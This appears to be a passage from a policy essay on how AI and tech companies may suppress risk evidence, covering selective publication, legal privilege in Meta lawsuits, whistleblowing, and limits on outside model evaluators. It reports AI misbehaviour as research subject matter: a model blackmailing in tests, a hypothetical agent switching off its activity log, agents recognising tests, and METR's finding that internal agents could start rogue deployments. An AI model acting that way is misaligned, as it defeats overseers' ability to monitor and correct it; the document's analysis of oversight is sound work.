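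OpenAI has since published at least one uncomfortable figure, in *The AI jobs transition framework* (April 2026), which puts 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk of automation in the short term. So the company had no blanket ban on such findings by then, though we can't tell from a report published four months after the WIRED article what the rules were before it. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) emphasised a more comforting result, that workers in the highest-risk occupations use AI for less than a quarter of their tasks when it could in theory handle 90%. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, by announcing "shifting demand", new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Readers of that summary alone wouldn't learn whether any freelancers had lost work.

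A company's leaders can also make criticism unpleasant for people outside its research teams. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, co-authored a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company, and chief executive Sam Altman "laid into" her for it, according to Fortune (2024). The paper was already written, but anyone who heard about this would have had a reason to be careful about what they wrote in later papers.

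### Dissolving the team

Dissolving a research team can end the studies it had planned. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and merged it into the company's broader research (Fortune, 2024). That October OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, the team Brundage led, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI with human-level abilities in every area. The economic researchers on that team moved under Chatterji.

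Neither decision proves suppression. OpenAI moved staff to other teams, and Brundage wrote that he was helping to transfer some projects. But the Superalignment team may have been freer to publish than most. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that, according to a former OpenAI employee, the team mostly had freedom to publish. If its members later had to get permission from product managers, the company could have lost some risk evidence without rejecting a single paper. To find out, someone would need a list of the projects from before the reorganisation and a record of what happened to each.

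### Safety hoarding

Companies may also withhold research that would make AI safer. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding", which it defines as choosing not to publish important safety research straight away for reasons related to commercial gain. The withheld research may offer a way to reduce a risk rather than evidence that the risk exists. Suppose a company finds a cheap way to stop models from cheating on programming tasks. If it keeps the method private, its products improve, but its rivals go on releasing models that cheat.

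The essay gives several reasons a company might keep its safety methods unpublished. Customers may pay more for "the only safe lab". A company with unpublished methods could comply first if the law became stricter. And if a method works but costs too much to use, publishing it could lead people to ask why the company isn't using it.

There is little evidence that this happens. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published". But Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk is published, though he allowed that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, remembered pushback on several such projects. Two Anthropic researchers described considerable freedom to publish, limited mostly by the effort it takes. These are only a few recollections,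 and the people who are easiest to reach may not be typical. Former staff may also have signed contracts that limit what they can say. None of the five people identified a specific method that a company hid and that would have made a rival's model safer.

The essay's closest parallel is the self-driving car industry. In interviews that Sandhaus and colleagues published in April 2025, people in that industry treated crash data as a competitive advantage, and one called data "the new gold". Crash data are expensive to collect and directly useful for building the product. Some AI safety research is also expensive and useful in this way, but a paper on how a model might deceive its developers may bring no sales.

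A commenter on the essay argued that a business buying a chatbot cares whether it leaks files, but has little reason to pay extra for a vendor that makes a global catastrophe less likely, because the business would bear only a tiny part of the harm. If that is right, AI companies have more reason to keep secret the methods that make products reliable than the methods that prevent disasters. But a single method often does both. For example, a model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own ends causes trouble for that customer and is also evidence of a wider danger.

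The essay's author is confident that the companies keep some safety research internal but is much less sure why, and thinks innocent reasons probably explain most of it. That seems right. All the large laboratories have also published safety work with no obvious commercial benefit. Anthropic, for example, reported that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in tests, and another commenter recalled "a lot of news articles vilifying Claude" as a result. Such coverage gives other companies a reason not to publish similar findings.

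### Telling innocent explanations from suppression

Four innocent explanations for not publishing a study come up repeatedly: the study was weak, writing it up would take too long, the results could help people misuse AI, or the results would help competitors. Each is sometimes true, and each can be tested against the company's other papers.

If a company is really blocking a study because it is weak, it should also block equally weak studies with flattering results, and it should want a better study of any important question. If the reason is the effort of publishing, the company should leave good and bad results unpublished at similar rates, and a two-page note should often be enough. Fear of misuse justifies removing the dangerous details, but usually not the conclusion that a danger exists, and the company could still show the details to a government or to other developers. Anthropic,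 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. Competition is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a poor reason to withhold a model's failure on a test.

Outsiders can't check any of these predictions from published papers alone, because they don't know what is missing. A public register of planned studies would help. Before collecting data, researchers would enter the question, method, number of participants or test runs, main measure and conditions for stopping early. Afterwards they would record whether they had published, delayed or abandoned the study, why, and at least the direction of any result. In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring registration of clinical trials, largely because drug companies had been selectively publishing their successful ones.

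Suppose a company finishes 40 registered studies, 20 reassuring and 20 worrying. It publishes 16 of the reassuring ones and 6 of the worrying ones. Without a register, readers see 22 papers, 73% of them reassuring. With a register, they can also see that 4 reassuring studies and 14 worrying ones are missing. Lack of time wouldn't easily explain that difference. The company might still argue that the worrying studies were worse, but outside experts could judge the registered methods without knowing the results. In Project Mercury's case, a register entry from 2020 would show whether Meta had considered the design sound before it saw the results.

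A register also addresses the problem Dye described, that a silent company may have nothing to disclose. Once a company has registered a study and the study's end date has passed, silence looks much more suspicious. The reproducibility rule that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for NeurIPS would not help here because it applies only once someone submits a paper. It addresses what they call an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure for more consequential claims, but for frontier safety, more consequential claims often come with less disclosure.

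Registering every experiment would be impractical, because an AI laboratory may run thousands of small ones in a week, most of them just to see what happens. A workable rule might cover studies of users, safety tests planned before a release, and any study the company intends to cite as evidence of safety. Sensitive entries, such as one for a biological weapons test, could stay sealed, with the company publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the document that lets anyone check later that nobody has changed it.

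Companies could still cheat by running pilots in secret and registering only the studies that looked promising. An auditor with access to computing records and staff might catch some of that. Companies could also evade a law that simply ordered them to publish their safety research by relabeling the work as ordinary product research. A register would have to list rejected proposals to include the loneliness study that the manager never approved.

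## Discouraging employees from recording their views on risk

An engineer can suspect that a model is dangerous long before anyone designs a study of it. Her opinion is also evidence of risk, but others can use it only if she writes it down or tells someone who can act on it. A company can discourage her from doing either by restricting what staff may write, by sending sensitive discussions through lawyers, by paying her in company shares, or by leaving her afraid of retaliation if she objects.

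The best-documented examples come from Meta and concern Instagram, Facebook and virtual-reality headsets. They are relevant here because Meta also builds AI models, but the documents don't show how its lawyers treat research on those models.

### Rules about what to write

Lawyers at any company have reason to care about what employees write, because opponents in a lawsuit can demand to see it. Two business associations, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, submitted the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) in a court case between other parties. The brief defends advising employees about what they put in writing, and cites a guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". The guide recommends that employees label opinions as opinions and avoid legal conclusions such as "this is negligence". Another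 handbook cited in the brief recommends telling staff to stop writing memos about a dispute altogether.

Some advice on how to write about risk improves the evidence, such as telling an engineer not to write "this model will escape" when she thinks the chance is one in ten. But a cautious lawyer might prefer "containment needs further work", and an executive who reads that can't tell whether the engineer thinks the chance is one in ten or one in a million.

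Meta tightened its rules on research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave Congress internal research on teenagers' mental health in 2021. Sattizahn (2025), a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that the company then instructed researchers how to write reports to limit the risk to Meta. Meta wrote in an internal FAQ that it had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics". It told the Washington Post that it had made the changes to keep research accurate and useful for product decisions. Savage (2025), who led research on young users of Meta's headsets, disputes that explanation in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. She says a company lawyer told her that the purpose was to "mitigate risk" to Meta. The quoted part of the FAQ also concerns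 risk, which fits her account better than Meta's.

### What legal privilege covers

Legal privilege protects a message only if a client is seeking legal advice in confidence from a lawyer acting as a lawyer, and has not since given up the protection. Privilege is meant to let people speak freely to a lawyer, so that the lawyer has a chance to talk them out of breaking the law. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia quoted an old remark that half of a decent lawyer's practice is telling clients "that they are damned fools and should stop".

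Copying a lawyer into an email is therefore not enough to make it privileged, and the company has to prove its claim of privilege if someone challenges it. Privilege also protects communications rather than the facts they describe. If an engineer tells a company lawyer that a model escaped its sandbox, a court won't normally make her repeat that conversation, but it can make her say whether the model escaped.

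In practice this leaves the company with a large advantage, because its own lawyers make the first decision about what to withhold. They list the withheld documents in a privilege log, which describes each one without revealing its contents. An opponent who reads "email to counsel regarding research" may not realise that the email concerns an escape.

The crime-fraud exception removes the protection when a client uses a lawyer's help to do wrong. In the District of Columbia, the challenger must show probable cause that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and misused the advice. The exception also covers other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", which could include destroying evidence. Probable cause means reasonable grounds for belief, a much lower standard than proof that a fraud took place. Some other American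 courts require the challenger to show that the misconduct more likely than not occurred.

### The fight over four Meta documents

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging violations of the District's consumer protection law. During the case, Meta handed over four documents and then took them back, claiming privilege. They were messages from between November 2022 and July 2023 in which Meta researchers passed on advice from the company's lawyers to each other.

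Two of them relayed advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits against Meta. The last was about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work.

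Williams read the documents privately and rejected two of the District's arguments, including that Meta had given up privilege when an executive said in a 2021 interview that it did not brush unwelcome research under the carpet. But on 23 October 2025 she held that the crime-fraud exception applied, because there was probable cause to think Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability in related lawsuits. She gave Meta seven days to produce the documents. Her finding was only of probable cause, and she noted in a footnote that whether Meta actually committed a crime, fraud or misconduct "is not a question before the Court".

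Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Two California courts accepted that argument in January 2026, when they considered the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees involved, and found that versions of the research from before and after the advice still existed. The state court in Los Angeles held that privilege covers advice about what direction future research should take, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

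The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice complained that Williams had refused to consider the sworn statements, and that under her reasoning almost any advice on avoiding lawsuits could lose its protection. The D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. That test is hard to meet, so the refusal doesn't mean that the appeal judges agreed with Williams.

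The Chamber is right that "obscuring liability" is a vague test, since a lawyer who corrects a careless sentence also makes a lawsuit harder for the plaintiff to win. But the California approach protects only people who are suing Meta and can demand both versions of a report. An executive who receives the edited version doesn't know there was another one. And if a lawyer talks a researcher out of doing a study, there is no earlier version for anyone to demand. A company could suppress a good deal of risk evidence this way without destroying any files or losing its privilege.

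Another dispute arose in August 2026, when a group of states took Meta to trial in California. A magistrate judge had earlier accepted that parts of a chat from 7 July 2023 were privileged. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, overruled this during the trial because the lawyers in the chat had been giving business advice (MLex, 2026). According to Law360's *'News To Me'*, the states revealed the same day that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before its chief executive, Adam Mosseri, saw it, in order to reduce his "litigation exposure risk".

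Mosseri said this was news to him. He also denied that the changes were a cover-up and testified, "I'm not trying to encourage my team to hide anything," according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. Both statements could be true. If lawyers remove the data before the presentation reaches him, he can honestly say he never saw it, but he also can't act on it.

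Meta's settlement ended the trial a day after that testimony. Ortutay and Chan (2026) put it at $17 billion in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The privilege disputes continued in related cases, and in September a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again. According to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, the plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and presented Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the usual label for a withheld document. The hats suggest that staff knew the label well enough to joke about it, but they are weak evidence of anything more.

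### The virtual-reality researchers

Savage and Sattizahn were two of six current and former Meta employees who made disclosures about research on children's safety in September 2025. Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025) says they filed with Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission. Whistleblower Aid represents all six, so it is writing as their advocate.

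Savage says Meta assigned her a lawyer who reviewed everything she wrote for anyone other than her manager. She and her colleagues saw lawyers reject topics as too "sensitive" or "risky", edit survey questions, remove information from finished reports and decide who could read them. When the lawyers wouldn't let her study how children were being harmed in virtual reality, she read public reviews in Meta's app store instead. In her opening testimony, *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) said the scrutiny grew so strict that she could not have published her early-2022 reports a year later.

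In one of Sattizahn's surveys of headset users, 44% reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Harm caused anxiety or stress for 47% of the women and 23% of the men. He says Meta then told him to describe the problem as industry-wide, and removed questions about psychological harm from later research because the answers were too "risky" to know. Calling the problem industry-wide might be defensible if other companies' headsets had the same problems, but his data came from Meta's users. Removing the questions is worse, because it left Meta unable to find out whether the problem was growing.

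Ten U.S. senators (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the disclosures, citing internal documents that described a "Social Issues Protocol", which required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. According to one whistleblower, researchers could not ask teenagers anything that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. The senators also asked for Meta's research on how its generative AI tools affect children, having seen a document about a survey of parents' worries on that subject from December 2023.

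Meta called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, that lawyers only advise and never edit results, and that research leaders choose the studies. A spokesman added that Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022.

Savage's best reply to the last point is that an approved study may never happen. Meta approved Project Horton, her proposal for research on verifying users' ages, and then dropped it. The company says it was already building parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage answers that the parental controls were already public when Meta approved the project, so they can't explain why Meta dropped it. We also can't tell from the total of 180 how many studies concerned children, or what researchers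 could put in the reports.

The claim that lawyers never edit results is hard to reconcile with the evidence from the Instagram trial. Meta could say that a presentation isn't a research result, or that advising someone to remove a passage isn't the same as removing it. But the difference between advising and removing would matter little to Savage's team, whose managers had repeatedly told them to defer to the lawyers. Most of what the six describe is still an allegation, supported by documents that senators have seen but that are mostly not public.

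### Pay in company shares

AI companies pay much of their staff partly in shares, including people who judge whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a risk assessor with $2 million in shares thinks her finding has a one in five chance of delaying a release, and that a delay would cut the share price by 10%. Reporting the finding would cost her $40,000 on average. For a researcher with $200 million in shares, it would cost $4 million. Few people hold that much, but International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions.

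Shares also give an assessor a reason to report danger, since a disaster or a lawsuit would hurt the price much more than a delay. That reason is weaker the sooner she can sell. If she can sell next spring, she loses nothing from a danger that comes to light in three years. Assessors who hold shares do have a conflict of interest, but there is no well-known case of one softening a finding to protect their shares, so this mechanism is still hypothetical.

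The obvious remedy is to pay risk assessors in cash instead of shares. Replacing $500,000 a year in shares for each of 50 assessors would cost $25 million a year, which a leading AI company could afford. Some people object that shares make a warning more convincing, because colleagues will listen to someone who stands to lose $2 million by giving it. Colleagues may also trust an assessor more if she is paid as they are. It would be better if they listened because of the evidence, but the objection has some force in a company where they don't.

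Paying risk assessors in cash instead of shares has other weaknesses. An assessor may still hold shares from an earlier job at the company, and her salary depends on her managers. The executives who decide what to do about her findings would keep their shares. If the share price is rising fast, good researchers might also avoid risk assessment because it pays less. I expect cash pay to help most with the few people who sign a risk report, and to do little about pressure from everyone else.

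### Fear of dismissal

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections. The company's stated reason was "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

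The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because objecting to launches is part of a safety executive's job. If she raises a serious objection every two months, a dismissal for any reason will come within two months of one. It would help to know when the complaint against her arrived, whether the people who dismissed her had been arguing with her about the launch, and what OpenAI did to other managers who faced similar complaints. OpenAI holds most of those records and has good privacy reasons not to publish them. If its lawyers ran the investigation, legal privilege may also cover some of them.

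Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, point out that the difficulty of proving retaliation also deters employees who are still at the company. An employee may decide against writing a critical memo because he thinks OpenAI might have dismissed a colleague for objecting, and that he couldn't prove it if the same thing happened to him. The uncertainty is also unfair to OpenAI if its stated reason for the dismissal is true.

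Most pressure is probably milder than dismissal. According to Whistleblower Aid, one of the Meta researchers told a manager that they felt uneasy about avoiding evidence of harm to children, and the manager told them to "swallow that ick". An AI company might leave a critic out of the next planning meeting or move her to a duller project, neither of which would be easy to challenge in court.

### Internal reporting channels

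The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit founded in Berlin, has interviewed current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Many did not know, understand or trust their employers' systems for reporting concerns. One said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", according to the Initiative's *Call on AI Companies*. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels. The Initiative doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and those who talk to a whistleblower organisation may be unusually distrustful.

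These channels matter because most people try them first. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. In the summer of 2025, the Initiative and a coalition of other groups asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and to provide data on how many reports they received, what came of them, how many people complained of retaliation and how much staff trusted the system. Of the six companies they examined, only OpenAI had published its policy at that point.

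One company, which The Information doesn't name, sent the Initiative a cease-and-desist letter. That is a strange response to a request for a document about procedures, which is unlikely to contain trade secrets. The Information also reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the ground that trade secrets might get out.

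OpenAI published a revised Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026, the same month as the disputed dismissal. The policy forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company policy, and confirms their right to go to government agencies. Employees can also report concerns anonymously by phone or online through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI has run since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). They still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

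The explicit mention of AI safety is valuable because many dangerous decisions are legal. But OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and only "certain issues" may reach the board's audit committee. An employee who thinks the legal team is suppressing a finding would therefore be reporting it to a group that includes that team. Employees also can't learn from the policy how earlier complaints ended, which is why the Initiative asked for data on outcomes.

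### Surveys and written dissent

An anonymous survey could collect opinions that staff won't give under their own names. A company might ask everyone who worked on a model how likely the model is to cause serious harm, and whether they have held back a concern in the past six months. Anonymity is difficult in a small team, however, because a manager may recognise a response about cybersecurity as coming from the one person who regularly raises it.

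A technique called randomised response gives stronger protection for yes-or-no questions. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little about any individual. Suppose staff are asked whether they have held back a concern, and 60% say yes. About 50 of those 60 percentage points come from people whose coin landed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so roughly 20% of staff have held back a concern. The coin flips also make the estimate less precise. With 100 respondents it could easily be 10 points too high or too low, and with ten it would be nearly useless.

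Even a well-designed survey has weaknesses. Frightened staff may not trust a coin flip to hide their individual answers. Managers can choose questions that are unlikely to reveal concerns, or publish the results only in years when they are good. An outside organisation could run the survey and promise to publish the results, but the company would have to agree to this before knowing what they were. Staff can also be wrong, particularly about parts of the model they never worked on.

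Anyone who helped assess a model could attach a signed disagreement to the risk report, much as a judge can publish a dissent. These dissents would record the reasons for a worry as well as how many people share it. Managers could ask for dangerous details to be removed but could not change a dissent's conclusion. Company lawyers would dislike this because they advise employees not to create such documents.

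When a report contains no dissents, readers may not be able to tell whether everyone agreed or nobody dared to object. Asking every assessor to mark "agree", "disagree" or "not enough information" would help a little, because it would make staying silent harder. A manager could still pick assessors who were likely to agree.

### Employees who speak publicly

Many AI company employees are clearly willing to speak publicly. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. International Business Times, drawing on Axios, describes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere who publicly criticise their employers' decisions and push executives towards stronger safety measures. Some have considerable freedom to discuss their work in public. This openness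 is hard to reconcile with a general ban on voicing concerns, and Meta's headset researchers had no comparable freedom.

But signing a letter with 1,100 other people is fairly safe, since no company could dismiss them all. A famous researcher who criticises her employer can find another job within days, which a junior risk assessor may not be able to do. The letter was also about policy, and did not require anyone to reveal that a particular model had failed a test. The two dozen sources who described unreleased models to Mills did reveal information of that kind, and they did so anonymously.

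## Restricting outside testers and auditors

If employees keep quiet about a danger, outsiders have to find it themselves. Some test a model at the company's invitation, and the company can set terms that limit what they find. Others test the public product without asking. A company can stop them by forbidding the research in its terms of service, closing their accounts or threatening to sue.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

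A company can avoid unwelcome findings by choosing who tests its model. Suppose three firms could test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, and one of them usually finds faults that the others miss. The company can hire either of the other two and truthfully announce that an independent firm tested its model. Firms that want more work will notice the choice, which gives them a reason to be less thorough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

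A company can also turn away an evaluator it has worked with before. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute had assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. Turning away one evaluator isn't suppression if an equally good one gets the model, but a government institute is hard to replace because it doesn't need the companies' money and may know classified facts about weapons.

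An evaluator that a company pays has a reason not to upset that company. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It discloses which companies pay, and it never accepts money that depends on the result. Even with these rules, it still hopes for another contract. Donors could pay instead, but the evaluator would still need the company to provide the model.

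### Version, depth and time

Evaluators need to know which version of a model they are testing. A company could give them a cautious version and release a more useful but more dangerous one. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) think companies have an incentive to do this, but they don't accuse any company of it, so it remains hypothetical. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing about its design. Someone would still have to check that the company put the right number on the model it released. Versions can also differ for innocent reasons, because developers keep changing a model until release, sometimes to fix faults that evaluators found.

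Safety training can also hide what a model is able to do. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, an evaluator can't tell whether it doesn't know how or has learned not to answer. To find out, she needs a "helpful-only" version, which the company hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests.

Outside testers may need to look inside the model. Black-box access only lets them send it questions and read its answers. Grey-box access shows them some of its internal workings, such as log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. White-box access lets them inspect all of the model's internal calculations and retrain it as their tests require.

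*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines depth, information and time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can do | Question the model, including helpful-only versions, and read its reasoning | Train it further on her own examples, see log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Inspect and change its internal calculations, test the safety filters directly |
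| What the company tells her | System prompt (the model's standing instructions), topics in the training data, safety measures, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods behind its internal tests | Full internal test reports and transcripts, detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

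Some important tests have fallen short of AL1. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that failed, but can run the tests they already have, which tend to catch only obvious problems. In public information, Charnock and colleagues found no company that had allowed more than 20 business days of access, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They concluded that companies could already offer AL2 without much danger.

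Hurel and colleagues adopted the three levels four months later, but moved the model's raw reasoning and its system prompt from AL1 to AL2. A company that advertised "AL1 access" could therefore be offering access with or without them, and evaluators have a much harder job if they can't read a model's reasoning.

A company can also say a little about its internal results without handing them over. OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. METR couldn't check the statement, but telling a specific lie would have been riskier for OpenAI than leaving out a result.

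### A danger that a shallow test would miss

Suppose a company's coding agent tries to switch off its own activity log in one of every 5,000 long tasks. An evaluator with black-box access and one week gives it 500 tasks. The chance that she never sees the behaviour is (1 − 1/5,000)^500, or about 90%. With four weeks and 2,000 tasks, she would still miss it 67% of the time.

The company's own engineers give the agent a million tasks a week, and it tries to switch off the log in about 200 of them. The evaluator, having seen no attempts in 500 tasks, can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 170. At the company's volume, that would allow up to 6,000 attempts a week. This calculation belongs in a careful report, but the company would probably leave it out of a press release and write only that outside testing found no such behaviour.

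With log-probabilities, the tester could stop the agent just before it chooses its next command and calculate the chance that it would switch off the log, without waiting for it to happen. But she would have to guess which command to look for, and at what point in which task. If the agent recognised the test and behaved better, the calculation would mislead her too.

An evaluator could find the problem much more easily by reading the company's records of what the agent did at work. None of the three access levels clearly includes those records, because the levels were designed for testing what a model can do. An evaluator with AL3 access to this agent could therefore never learn about the 200 attempts.

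### Working inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face. The behaviour behind the attack arose long before a final version existed, so no test of that version could have caught it.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support before it continues:

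- training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' controls
- strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so
- it never tried to do so while the company was using it internally
- anyone monitoring its reasoning would notice if it planned to

An evaluator who gets only the finished model can test the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. She needs training records for the first and internal logs for the third.

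Leaders of frontier AI companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September 2026. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

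OpenAI's programme has led to a public dispute. Sam Altman pledged the same level of access on 12 September, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November don't provide it. He still welcomed the agreements, because the evaluators were credible and OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. Apollo was to send six people for four months. OpenAI promised it "selected" models and "relevant" training data, which let OpenAI decide which models and data to share.

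By early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also accused Meinke of trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Meinke's account of how much OpenAI narrowed the access is still an allegation, but if he is right, Apollo could check at most part of its first claim. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI might offer more access later, and it may have wanted to start small. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, said the limits could leave Apollo unable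 to reach a definitive finding.

The public can follow this argument partly because Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI lets Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this term essential. Under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, Apollo might have had to choose between leaving without explanation and publishing a narrow report that looked like a broad one.

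Narrow assessments can be useful when readers know how narrow they are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that covers only OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce announced the questions, the expected publications and the working conditions in advance, which should keep readers from mistaking its report for a judgement of OpenAI's overall safety.

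### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, before these programmes began, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

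METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have made these deployments robust against a serious effort to shut them down, though METR expected robust rogue deployments to become more plausible within months. Outsiders could hardly have reached this conclusion by testing public chatbots.

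METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes for accuracy or to add information.

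Any company could leave the pilot without explanation until it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and withdrew, which is the ambiguous silence that Dye described. Without this option, however, METR might have had fewer participants and perhaps no report at all.

METR also had to take some information on trust. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), its case for monitoring agents' reasoning relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. It learned of some incidents because the companies chose to report them privately, and an evaluator in that position can't be sure it has heard about them all. Anthropic was the only company where a METR researcher also spent weeks testing the monitoring systems from inside.

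METR acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both its option to withdraw and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor very relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend because a reader deciding which company to trust would want to compare them. METR stands by its conclusions, and said that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

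### What companies and evaluators need to keep secret

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the companies' case for limits on outside testing. They want assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after proving that they can protect secrets. Developers decide when to involve an assessor and how deeply. The Forum believes outside tests complement a company's internal work but can't replace it, because the company's staff know the system better and few outside organisations can do the work well.

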